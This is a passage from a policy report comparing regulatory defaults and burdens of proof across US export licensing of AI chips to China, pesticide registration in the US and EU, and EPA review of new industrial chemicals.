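Commerce put the telecoms company Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in May 2019 and added SMIC in December 2020. Huawei's suppliers faced a presumption of denial, though Commerce later reviewed licences for some technology below the 5G level case by case. For SMIC, the presumption covered only items uniquely needed to make the most advanced chips, and Commerce reviewed everything else case by case.

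In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of BIS's licensing decisions between 9 November 2020 and 20 April 2021, a period that began a few weeks before SMIC's listing. BIS granted Huawei's suppliers 113 licences worth about $61 billion and SMIC's suppliers 188 licences worth about $42 billion. It approved 69% of the applications to supply Huawei and more than 90% of those to supply SMIC.

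The dollar values greatly overstate what the suppliers shipped. A licence usually lasts four years, and an applicant has good reason to request the largest quantity it might sell, since asking for more has no downside. Two suppliers competing for one order can both get licences covering it. SMIC's entire revenue in 2020 was about $3.9 billion, so it could not have bought $42 billion of supplies in anything close to six months. Huawei bought about $11 billion of components from American companies in 2018, before the blacklisting, and at that rate it would have taken more than five years to buy $61 billion worth.

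If BIS approves 69% of applications under what is mostly a presumption of denial, it must either find that many applicants have made a convincing case or be applying something closer to case-by-case review. Some of the approvals, though, were for older technology that the policy treated more leniently. Companies that expect a refusal also don't apply, so the applications BIS receives are stronger than the average potential application.

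When the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its licensing policy for some AI chips in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it predicted about 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply under case-by-case review. A presumption of denial can therefore stop many sales by discouraging applications, without any recorded refusals.

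The approval rate also depends on whether applications returned without action are counted. Of the applications for exports to China that BIS completed in 2021, it approved about 67%, denied 9% and returned the rest without action. Excluding the returned applications, the approval rate is 88%. A company whose application is returned still can't export, so the lower figure better describes how often BIS gave permission.

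BIS can take back a licence more easily than the FDA can withdraw a drug or the NRC can close a reactor. It can revoke any export licence without notice, and in May 2024 Commerce revoked licences that had allowed Intel and Qualcomm to sell laptop and phone chips to Huawei. But revocation only stops future shipments, and BIS cannot recover chips that have already reached China.

### The H20: a ban, a reversal and a revenue share

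The United States issued its first general rules limiting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just within those limits and sold it to China without a licence until 9 April 2025. On that day the government told Nvidia it would need one, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mainly for H20 stock and purchase commitments, and could not ship another $2.5 billion of orders that quarter.

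Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China, Clearing Nvidia and AMD* that the administration reversed course three months later. Nvidia announced in July that officials had assured it they would grant the licences. In this simplest form of erosion, the licence requirement stayed in place, but officials had settled the outcome of the applications in advance, which made the review policy irrelevant.

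In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and MI308 chips in China. President Trump said he had first asked for 20%. The legal basis was doubtful, since the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The payment also did nothing to reduce the risk that the chips would be used in a Chinese supercomputer, which had been the government's objection in April. The government would be paid only if it granted the licences, whereas the FDA, which also depends on fees from the companies it reviews, collects them whether or not it approves a drug.

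Chinese officials questioned the security of Nvidia's H20 chip and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD the MI325X, in return for a 25% cut, according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' analyses. The export regulations measure a chip by its total processing performance, which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than six times the H20's score of about 2,400.

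BIS carried out the decision in January 2026. It moved chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The MI325X scores about 20,900, so BIS appears to have set the threshold to fit products the President had already chosen. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, scores well above that threshold.

To qualify for the more lenient review, an exporter has to meet several conditions:

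- Sales to China must not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity that would serve them.
- The computing power sold to China in a given product can be at most half of what American customers have received.
- The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the exporter must name remote users from China and six other countries.
- Neither the buyer nor any remote user may be a military or intelligence user, as the regulations define those terms.
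- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment in the United States.

An application with neither this certification nor a commitment to supply it before export still faces a presumption of denial. So do re-exports and shipments from other countries, as the law firm Covington (2026) points out. Nvidia's chips are made mostly in Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States on their way to China. The day after BIS issued the rule, Trump imposed a 25% import tariff on certain advanced chips, which lets the government collect revenue on these China-bound chips without a formal export tax.

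The rule puts a heavy burden of production on the exporter, but much of the evidence doesn't show who will use the chips. A laboratory can confirm that a chip is no faster than the application claims, but to judge who will be using it a year later, BIS relies largely on what the buyer tells the exporter, plus any checks BIS chooses to make. Even when the exporter has supplied everything, the rule doesn't specify how sure officials must be that the sale is safe, or whether they should approve or deny the licence if they are unsure.

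BIS reversed the default for AI chips without asking for public comment, as the 2018 act allows, and the change took effect on the day it was published. The rule was only a few pages long, whereas Congress had to amend a statute to change the default for drugs in 1962.

### From approval to shipment

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the first detailed figures on how BIS had applied the new policy. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and approvals for more than 879,000, or about 26%. The approvals covered 21 applications, as J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) notes, and ran from December 2025 to May 2026. This rate is not comparable with the much higher approval rate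 for Huawei's suppliers, which counts applications of any size rather than chips. Some of the remaining requests may also have been awaiting a decision.

The buyers included Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000), all of which are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this raised doubts about whether Commerce had done any serious security review. Being on the Pentagon's list does not by itself make a company a "military end user" under the export rules, so the approvals may have been lawful, but BIS has not published its reasons for them. Commerce replied that the January rule had added significant security requirements, and Nvidia said the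 approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

McGuire also described these chips as "shipped", but most had not been. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. If five had, the total would be about 50,000, or under 6% of the number approved. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

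The Chinese government seems to have held back sales at least as much as the American one. When BIS issued the January rule, Roy (2026) reported in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said China was "rejecting" the H200.

### The defence bill

Congress is now trying to take some of the decision away from BIS. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to tighten chip licensing, despite opposition from a prominent figure in the White House (Roll Call, 2026). *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that lawmakers moved three measures on exports to China into the annual defence bill in July, and that Beijing objected. In September, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that the two companies had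 lobbied the administration to soften or remove the chip provisions. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) outlines three bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would limit sales and servicing of the machines that make such chips. Scott was the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed, but as of 4 December Congress had not passed the defence bill.

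For chips below the Blackwell level, the Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to block a licence. This would be another silence rule that favours exporters, because the licence would go ahead if Congress did nothing. The bill borrows the idea from arms sales. Congress has had a similar power over those for decades but has never stopped a sale by passing a resolution against it, partly because the President can veto the resolution. The 18-month ban would probably matter more, since it would leave BIS no discretion.

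The administration is not united behind further limits. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no more restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). In 2025 Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence bill. At a hearing on 3 December, Senator Jim Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million fighting the measure.

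### Revenue, substitutes and security

Nvidia made $17 billion in revenue from China, including Hong Kong, in the year to January 2025, about 13% of its total. Huang has estimated that the Chinese market for AI chips could be worth $50 billion a year. By late 2026 Nvidia was telling investors to expect nothing from China, though it still earned $2.4 billion there in one quarter from less advanced chips.

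Lost revenue alone is a weak reason to accept a security risk. The argument about substitutes is more serious. If Chinese developers cannot buy American chips, they will buy Huawei's, write their software for them, and pay for Huawei's next generation. Refusing a licence would then do little to slow China's AI and would help build a competitor the United States cannot control. Kessler defended the January rule partly on these grounds, saying in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that H200 sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In the threshold formula, substitutes reduce the loss from a wrongful approval, because China would get much of the computing power anyway, and increase the loss from a wrongful refusal.

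The argument that export restrictions help Huawei holds only if Chinese companies would have bought American chips without them, and if those purchases would have held Huawei back. Beijing's lack of enthusiasm for the H20 and H200 is evidence against both conditions. If Chinese officials let companies import only the chips that domestic factories can't yet supply, American sales will fill gaps in supply without taking customers from Huawei.

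The security argument rests mainly on the size of those gaps. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. BIS approved more than four times as many American chips in six months. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that witnesses and lawmakers at a January 2026 hearing warned that wider access would speed up China's AI and military development. Mast said at the hearing that China would probably overtake the United States if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely. The same chips can train a shopping assistant or a system for picking military targets, so a buyer's assurances about use are hard to check and can become false after delivery.

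Smuggling makes those assurances even less credible. At the December hearing, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He denied that Nvidia had broken export rules. The company is investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, diverted chips to China, and has found no proof that it did (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). The Justice Department is also investigating.

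Opponents of the controls can argue that smuggling shows how little refusing a licence achieves. That depends on how many chips are smuggled, which nobody knows well. Smugglers have to pay more, buy in smaller lots and do without the maker's support, so a leaky ban can still leave China with far fewer chips than open sales would. Mast instead treated diversion and espionage as reasons to pass the Chip Security Act. In a statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he said that exporters "need confidence" that the chips don't reach the Chinese military. Location tracking would supply some of the evidence that BIS now lacks, although it would show only where a chip is, not what it is computing.

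Both sides can also claim that their opponents' mistake would be permanent. BIS can refuse a licence today and grant it next year, but it cannot recover an exported chip, which favours waiting. However, a Chinese chip industry that has grown while sheltered by American export controls will not shrink if the United States lifts them.

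## Pesticide registration

American law puts the burden of persuasion on a pesticide's manufacturer for as long as the product is on sale. This is stricter than the rules for drugs and reactors, where the burden moves towards the agency after approval. But the manufacturer can usually keep selling the pesticide while officials decide whether it has met the burden, which can take years.

### Registration under protest

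The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act of 1947 required companies to register pesticides before selling them. The Department of Agriculture ran the system and mostly checked that labels were accurate. If it told a company that a product did not comply, the company could insist on registration "under protest". The department had to grant it, so the system was not really licensing. The National Academies' *FIFRA and the RPAR Process* explains that the product went on sale and the government then had to prove it ineffective or unsafe.

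*Public Law 88-305* (1964) ended protest registration. The department now had to refuse to register any product whose maker would not correct it, and all existing protest registrations lapsed the day the law took effect.

Removing a registered product was still slow. A company that ignored a cancellation notice lost its registration after 30 days. A company that objected could ask for a scientific committee and then a public hearing, and keep selling in the meantime. The legal time limits for this process added up to 390 days, not counting the hearing. The department could stop sales at once only to prevent an "imminent hazard to the public".

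### Weighing risk against benefit

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took over pesticide regulation in 1970. Two years later, Congress told it to refuse any product that would cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". To decide whether a risk is unreasonable, the agency has to weigh the pesticide's benefits, including economic and social ones, against its costs. Unlike the NRC when it judges adequate protection, EPA therefore has to consider a product's value to farmers.

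A new pesticide's value depends on the alternatives. Suppose an insecticide would do $100 million of damage if it proved harmful, and would save growers $50 million compared with leaving the crop untreated. Under the threshold formula, EPA should accept up to a 50% chance of harm. If growers could save $45 million with another, harmless product, the new one adds only $5 million, and the threshold falls to 5%.

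Pesticide residues in food must pass a separate test. Since 1996, EPA has had to find "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from them, and it can give little weight to growers' profits. A pesticide whose benefits justify its risks in the field can therefore still fail because of the residue it leaves on food.

### Who has to prove what when EPA wants a product off the market

In 1969 environmental groups asked the Department of Agriculture to cancel every registration of DDT, but the department declined. A federal appeals court held in 1971 that once someone had raised a substantial question about a pesticide's safety, the manufacturer had to justify keeping it registered.

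The same court explained the rule more fully in a case about heptachlor and chlordane, two insecticides made only by Velsicol. In December 1975 EPA suspended most uses of both while a longer cancellation case went on. It relied on five studies of mice and one of rats, and on surveys that had found residues in the body fat of more than 90% of Americans. The judge at EPA's hearing had advised against suspension because he was "hesitantly unwilling" to find that the chemicals conclusively caused cancer in animals. The head of the agency overruled him. Velsicol and the Secretary of Agriculture, Earl Butz, then went to court, arguing that EPA was the proponent of the suspension and so bore the burden of proof under the Administrative Procedure Act.

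The D.C. Circuit's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) rejected the argument. EPA had to present enough evidence to show a hazard, and Velsicol then had to show that the products were safe or that their benefits outweighed the risks. The court reasoned that Congress had created suspension to protect people while both sides gathered fuller evidence. If EPA had to prove the hazard first, it could never suspend a product in time. The pesticide rule therefore avoids the circularity that the NRC faced at Davis-Besse.

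The court also read "burden of proof" in the Administrative Procedure Act as meaning only the duty to present evidence, but the Supreme Court rejected that reading in Ondecko's case in 1994. The pesticide rule now depends on the pesticide statute making an exception to the Act. The D.C. Circuit had read the statute that way in earlier cases, and EPA's regulations still follow that reading.

### The rebuttable presumption against registration

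The 1972 law also required EPA to review about 35,000 products already on sale. To decide which ones needed close attention, the agency adopted a procedure in late 1975 called the rebuttable presumption against registration.

Evidence of any one of several hazards triggered the presumption:

- a low lethal dose for people, domestic animals or wildlife
- tumours or genetic mutations, or other lasting harm in test animals
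- a likely fall in the population of a species that was not the target, or deaths among an endangered one
- the lack of any antidote or first aid for a single poisoning

If a product met one of these criteria, EPA had to publish a notice presuming against it. The manufacturer then had 45 days, or 105 with good cause, to show that EPA had misread the evidence, that restrictions on use would make significant harm unlikely, or that the benefits exceeded the risks. EPA then drafted a decision and sent it to the Department of Agriculture and a scientific panel for comment. Congress had added both reviews in 1975, after complaints that EPA neglected farming. According to the National Academies, the panel was partly meant to stop EPA from treating a lack of knowledge about a chemical as grounds for banning it.

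The whole procedure should have taken about 300 days after the notice. By mid-1979 EPA had started fewer than 30 cases and finished seven, or about two a year. The head of its pesticide programme thought about 65 active ingredients (the chemicals that kill the pest) were of major significance. If all of them had triggered the presumption, EPA would have needed more than 30 years at that rate.

Manufacturers also disliked a trigger that ignored benefits and dose. A tumour in a test animal could start a case, and customers would read that the government presumed against the product long before anyone had weighed the evidence. In 1978 Congress required EPA to have "a validated test or other significant evidence" before opening such a case, and in 1985 EPA replaced the procedure with one called Special Review. The regulation, reproduced by J. J. Keller, keeps the burden of persuasion "always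 on the proponent(s) of registration". But it provides that EPA *may* open a review when the criteria are met, where the old rule provided that it must. Manufacturers still had to persuade the agency if it asked, but the agency no longer had to ask. EPA's *Special Review Process* counts more than 100 pesticides reviewed under the two procedures since the 1970s. (The EU's AI Act also uses a rebuttable presumption, with computing power as the trigger.)

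### Conditional registration

Companies struggled to produce the data that the 1972 law required. The law also treated newcomers unfairly, since a company copying an old product needed a full set of modern studies while the original stayed on sale without them. In 1978 Congress allowed EPA to register some products before all the data had arrived, a form of conditional approval like accelerated approval for drugs. It covers three situations:

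- **Copies.** The product is identical or very similar to a registered one, and would not significantly increase the risk.
- **New uses.** The company has supplied satisfactory data on an additional use of a registered pesticide, and the use would not significantly increase the risk.
- **New active ingredients.** The company has not had time to complete a recently required study, sales in the meantime would not cause unreasonable adverse effects, and the product is in the public interest.

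The company usually has one to four years to supply what is missing.

In March 2013 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, reported that EPA had used conditional registration for 65% of some 16,000 pesticides. NRDC (2013) called this a "loophole" that Congress had meant EPA to use sparingly. That August, GAO's *EPA Should Take Steps to Improve Its Oversight of Conditional Registrations* (2013) gave the count in EPA's database as 11,205 out of 16,156, or 69%.

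EPA replied that the database was wrong. The software could not change an entry from conditional to unconditional after a company supplied its data, and staff had used the conditional label for unrelated matters, such as approvals that depended on a change of wording on the packet. The Pesticide Action Network, a campaign group, says an internal EPA review found that staff had misused conditional registration 98% of the time between 2004 and 2010. Campaigners took this as proof of abuse, but EPA's explanation suggests otherwise, because an approval mislabelled as conditional may have had no studies missing.

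The count of 11,205 is therefore a poor measure of how many products lacked evidence. GAO's more damaging finding was that EPA could not tell how many did. EPA's 20 product managers each handled about 800 registrations and tracked deadlines with spreadsheets, handwritten notes and memory. EPA said it had checked 544 conditional registrations and found that companies had completed 96% of the required actions on time, but GAO could not confirm the figure because EPA could not find all the supporting documents. GAO had reported in 1986 that EPA lacked a tracking system.

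In some cases, EPA's follow-up was years late. EPA conditionally registered a product containing the weedkiller foramsulfuron in 2002, and two studies of its effects on other plants were due in 2004. The agency did not notice that they were missing until 2012, and it cancelled the product the next year. In another case, a company submitted a study of the insecticide acetamiprid and honeybees in 2001, and EPA had still not reviewed it a decade later.

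EPA officials could not recall a case in which data supplied after a conditional registration had led them to cancel it. Their first judgements may have been sound, but a flawed study also has less effect once a product is on sale. EPA registered the insecticide clothianidin in 2003 on condition that Bayer study its long-term effects on honeybees. The agency accepted the study in 2007 and found deficiencies in it when it reviewed it again in 2010, but kept the product registered because it judged that the approved uses still met the legal standard.

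Some conditionally registered products fail for reasons other than missing data. EPA registered the weedkiller Imprelis in August 2010 and ordered DuPont to stop selling it a year later, after reports that it was injuring spruces and pines. The outstanding studies concerned toxicity and reproduction, and might well have missed the damage to trees.

EPA has since improved its records. EPA's *Conditional Registration* (2014) lists staff training, new database codes and a public web page. The agency's table of registrations from 2000 to 2023 notes a "vast number of completed requirements" and few uncompleted ones. But the table covers only new active ingredients, not copies and new uses, which an EPA official told GAO made up the bulk of conditional registrations.

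### Emergencies and late reviews

EPA can also let a state or federal agency use a pesticide for an unregistered purpose in an emergency, usually for up to a year. The emergency must be urgent and out of the ordinary, though a pest that returns every summer can still qualify. In a crisis, a state can authorise the use itself for 15 days.

The insecticide sulfoxaflor shows how exemptions can weaken a refusal to register a product. In 2013 EPA first proposed to register it conditionally because the studies on bees were inadequate, then registered it unconditionally without waiting for better ones. A federal appeals court struck down the registration in 2015 for lack of evidence. Over the next few years, EPA still repeatedly allowed states to use sulfoxaflor on cotton and sorghum under emergency exemptions. Growers had few good alternatives, and each exemption covered a limited area. In 2019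 EPA registered those uses again.

Late reviews affect far more products. In 1972, Congress gave EPA four years to re-examine every pesticide on sale, and the agency finished in 2008. EPA must now review each pesticide every 15 years. The first round of these reviews was due by October 2022, but Congress extended the deadline to October 2026. EPA was still issuing decisions in the last week before that deadline, including one on a plant growth regulator on 28 September (Aidala, 2026, *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision*). A farm bill that Congress was considering in December would move the deadline to 2031, nine years after the original date, according to *The Farm Bill Deal Is Still a Chemical Industry Wish List* (Common Dreams, 2026), an opinion piece opposing the bill.

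A product stays registered if EPA misses the review deadline. The agency can suspend a registration if the company does not supply new data, but only after demanding them. A company loses sales for every month of delay in registering a new pesticide, but it can keep selling an old one during a review, so it has little reason to hurry the review.

### Dicamba

Dicamba is a weedkiller from the 1960s that can evaporate after spraying and drift onto neighbouring fields. Monsanto, which Bayer bought in 2018, developed soybeans and cotton that survive it, so that farmers could spray whole fields in summer. Many farmers wanted to do this because weeds had become resistant to glyphosate, the usual weedkiller. But dicamba evaporates more readily in hot weather, which makes drift more likely when it is sprayed in summer.

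EPA approved this use in November 2016 for two years. Monsanto said its new formulation evaporated less than older ones, but it had not let university scientists test that claim before the launch, Reuters reported in 2017. In the first summer, drifting dicamba damaged an estimated 3.6 million acres of ordinary soybeans. The approval would have lapsed in November 2018 if EPA had done nothing. Instead, EPA added restrictions and extended it for two more years.

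A federal appeals court struck down the extension in June 2020. Because the extension was a conditional registration for a new use, EPA had to find that it would not significantly increase the risk. The court held that EPA had understated the damage and ignored other costs, including that farmers were buying dicamba-tolerant seed to protect themselves from their neighbours' spraying. Any test that weighs benefits could wrongly count such defensive purchases as demand for the product, when they result from the harm it does.

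EPA let farmers use up existing stocks of dicamba until the end of July 2020, and in October it approved dicamba again, this time for five years. It received about 3,500 reports of damage in 2021. In February 2024 a federal court in Arizona struck down that approval too, because EPA had not asked for public comment as the law required. EPA again let farmers use existing stocks that summer.

In February 2026 EPA approved dicamba for two more growing seasons with some restrictions (Hickman 2026, *Analysis-Pesticide makers stack wins against US environmental, public health groups*). So the two rulings kept farmers from spraying it on these crops only in the summer of 2025. Before then, they had used it for nearly five years in total under approvals that courts later found unlawful.

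The Center for Biological Diversity's *Documents* (2026) describes records showing that EPA had offered Bayer a range of possible restrictions, from more to less protective. The options Bayer chose in May 2025 were similar to what EPA proposed in July and closely resembled the final rules. Agencies often discuss label wording with applicants, and a manufacturer knows its product best. But asking a company how much protection is enough gives the party with the burden of persuasion a say in the standard it must meet. The Center, which opposes dicamba, sued in September for records about two EPA officials who had previously lobbied for the chemical and soybean industries.

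### The European Union

Under the EU's pesticide law, Regulation 1107/2009, the European Commission, together with the member states, approves active ingredients. The member states then authorise the products that contain them.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Risks weighed against benefits, with a stricter test for food residues | No harmful effect on health and no unacceptable effect on the environment |
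| Length of approval | Usually no end date, with a review every 15 years | Usually up to 10 years at first and up to 15 on renewal |
| Burden of persuasion if the authority acts early | Manufacturer | Commission |
| Effect of a late review | Sales continue | The Commission extends the approval if the applicant is not to blame |
| Emergency use | Usually up to a year | Up to 120 days |

An applicant in the EU must show that its ingredient meets the criteria. With narrow exceptions, the regulation rules out ingredients that officials classify as known or presumed causes of cancer, genetic mutation or harm to reproduction, however useful they are to farmers. For these hazards, the regulation gives almost no weight to wrongful refusals.

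The EU's General Court held in 2018 that to restrict an ingredient before its approval expires, the Commission must show that the ingredient no longer meets the approval criteria. This is weaker than the American rule. The expiry date is meant to make up for that, because at renewal the applicant must prove its case again and the Commission can refuse without proving harm.

Late reviews have undermined this. The regulation requires the Commission to extend an expiring approval if the review is late for reasons beyond the applicant's control, and extensions became routine. The approval of boscalid, a fungicide, should have ended in 2018 but was still in force in February 2025, when the General Court ruled that the Commission may not grant extensions automatically and must check whether the applicant contributed to the delay. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making most approvals unlimited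 in time, which would bring the European system closer to the American one.

Emergency authorisations have caused similar disputes. The EU restricted clothianidin and two related insecticides in 2013, partly because of gaps in the evidence about bees, and banned them outdoors in 2018. Several governments then issued emergency authorisations so farmers could keep using them on sugar beet. The EU's food safety agency examined 17 of these in 11 countries and found them all justified, mostly for lack of alternatives. In January 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that governments could not use the emergency procedure to allow seeds treated with products the EU had expressly banned.

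### The case for faster access

Growers and manufacturers mostly complain about delay, since EPA seldom refuses a product outright. In one period that a critic of the agency studied, it approved 1,190 pesticide products and turned down 71, according to Common Dreams (2020). Where the records gave a reason for turning a product down, it was a missing study or a problem with packaging. (Companies can drop weak applications before EPA rules on them, so the 94% approval rate overstates how easy it is to get through.)

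Delay hurts growers because farming is seasonal, and if an approval comes a few weeks after planting, they may have to wait a year. Growers of fruit, vegetables and other specialty crops have fewer products to choose from, so they suffer more when one is late or its target pest becomes resistant. GAO surveyed interested groups, and 14 of the 17 respondents from consumer, industry, legal, farming and state government bodies saw significant benefits in conditional registration, mainly faster access. Half of those 14 said it encouraged innovation. However, the auditors chose whom to ask, so the results are weak evidence of opinion in general.

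The National Academies cited an estimate from the 1970s that American farmers spent $2.2 billion a year on chemical pest control and gained $8.7 billion in output, about four dollars for each dollar spent. This average across all pesticides doesn't measure how much one more would add when others already control the same pest.

The best argument for approving new pesticides quickly is that they can replace more dangerous ones. A farmer who cannot buy a new insecticide will usually spray an old one, and EPA identified clothianidin in 2003 as an alternative to older, more toxic products. When new products have to pass a strict test before sale and old ones stay on sale through years of overdue review, the law protects the older chemicals from safer competitors. Approving new products sooner would help, but so would finishing the reviews of old ones on time, which manufacturers have less reason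 to ask for.

Faster approval also depends more on correcting mistakes later, and lawsuits have become a less reliable way to do that. Hickman reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court limited thousands of claims that Bayer had failed to warn users that glyphosate causes cancer. If injured users are less likely to win damages, a manufacturer has less to lose from a wrongful approval.

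## New industrial chemicals: a default that Congress reversed

The Toxic Substances Control Act covers the chemicals in paints, plastics, solvents and most other manufactured goods, apart from products such as pesticides and drugs that have their own laws. Under the original 1976 Act, a company that notified EPA of a new chemical could start making it after 90 days if the agency did nothing. Since June 2016, the company has had to wait for EPA's finding on the chemical's risk. Congress made a similar change for drugs in 1962, but there are better figures for chemicals on what the agency did before and after the change.

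### The testing trap

The 1976 Act did not require a company to test a new chemical. The company's notice to EPA had to describe the chemical, its likely uses and volumes, and any test results the company already had. Testing could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a bad result would give EPA a reason to act. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) reports that most notices contained no test data, and only about 15% included health or safety data.

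To make up for this, EPA scientists made predictions by comparing the new chemical's molecular structure with those of chemicals already tested. In a 2001 study of polymers, the manufacturer PPG Industries found that EPA's models predicted toxicity to rainbow trout very well but were wrong about the growth of algae in around a quarter of cases. EPA believed its models erred towards false alarms. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency dropped about 80% of new chemicals from review without a formal determination, and companies were then free to sell them.

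EPA could restrict a new chemical if it lacked the information to judge it and the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", or if large amounts would reach people or the environment. By 2005 companies had submitted about 32,000 new chemicals, and EPA's reviews had led to some action on about 3,500 of them. Companies withdrew their notices for over 1,600, sometimes after EPA had said it was planning controls. EPA issued orders covering more than 1,200 others. For about 570, it required companies to notify it again before any significant new use. Without that requirement, a company could describe a small niche product in its notice and later make far more of it for other purposes.

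The Act was even weaker on the 62,000 chemicals already on sale when EPA began its reviews in 1979. To require tests on one of them, EPA had to issue a regulation, after finding that the existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and exposure was or might be substantial. To use the risk ground, EPA needed some evidence of risk before it could get the tests that would show the risk, much as the NRC did at Davis-Besse. The exposure ground did not require evidence of risk, but EPA seldom had good figures on exposure either.

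EPA took two to ten years to finish a testing rule, and by 2005 it had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals. In 1998 it looked for public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in large volumes, and found a full set of basic results for 7% and no data for 43%.

Even strong evidence of harm was not always enough for EPA to ban a chemical. EPA spent ten years and reviewed more than 100 studies before it banned almost all asbestos products in 1989. Two years later, a federal appeals court overturned much of the ban because EPA had not shown that it was the "least burdensome" way to control the risk. The court held that EPA should have started with the mildest option and worked out the costs and benefits of each one in turn. GAO told Congress that by 2006 EPA had banned or limited only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals in 30 years.

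### What Congress changed in 2016

Under the Lautenberg Act, which took effect on 22 June 2016, EPA has to reach one of three main conclusions about every new chemical:

- **It presents an unreasonable risk.** EPA must ban or restrict it.
- **It may present one, or there is too little information to tell.** EPA must issue an order that controls the risk, and can require tests.
- **It is not likely to present one.** The company can start production.

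EPA can no longer consider costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. Congress also let EPA order the tests it needs for a review without first finding a risk. If EPA misses the 90-day limit, it has to refund the company's fee, but the chemical stays off the market.

Opponents of a new chemical now have an EPA decision to challenge in court. *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that two non-profit organisations sued in August 2026 over EPA's approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors. Under the 1976 Act, EPA would often have let the 90-day review period end without a decision, leaving opponents little to sue over.

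Congress reversed the default only for new chemicals. A chemical already on sale stays on the market while EPA evaluates it, and EPA still has to find an unreasonable risk before it can impose restrictions. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that EPA had missed the extended deadline for nine of its first ten evaluations. EPA found that all ten chemicals presented an unreasonable risk, but by February 2023 it had proposed restrictions on only one, asbestos. It banned the one type of asbestos still in use in March 2024, 35 years after its first attempt.

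### Slower reviews

From 2017 to May 2022, EPA finished at most 14% of each year's new chemical reviews within 90 days. More than half of each year's reviews took over six months. One in ten of the notices that companies filed in 2018 was still under review in May 2022.

EPA disputes that it missed these deadlines. Its rules let a company voluntarily suspend the 90-day review period, and in almost every late case the company had done so. But companies had little choice, because if they refused, EPA would have to rule on an unfinished file and would probably issue a restrictive order.

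EPA mainly blamed a lack of staff. Before 2016 it had made formal determinations on about a fifth of new chemicals; afterwards it had to make one on every new chemical, with roughly the same budget. In fiscal year 2022 its toxic chemicals office had the equivalent of 305 full-time staff but thought it needed 374. That June, the division that reviews new chemicals had two human health assessors. The 2016 law allows fees to cover up to a quarter of the programme's costs, but the fees EPA set in 2018 brought in about 13% of a cost estimate that the agency called "artificially low". In 2024 EPA raised the standard fee for a notice to $37,000, compared with $16,000 under the 2018 rule.

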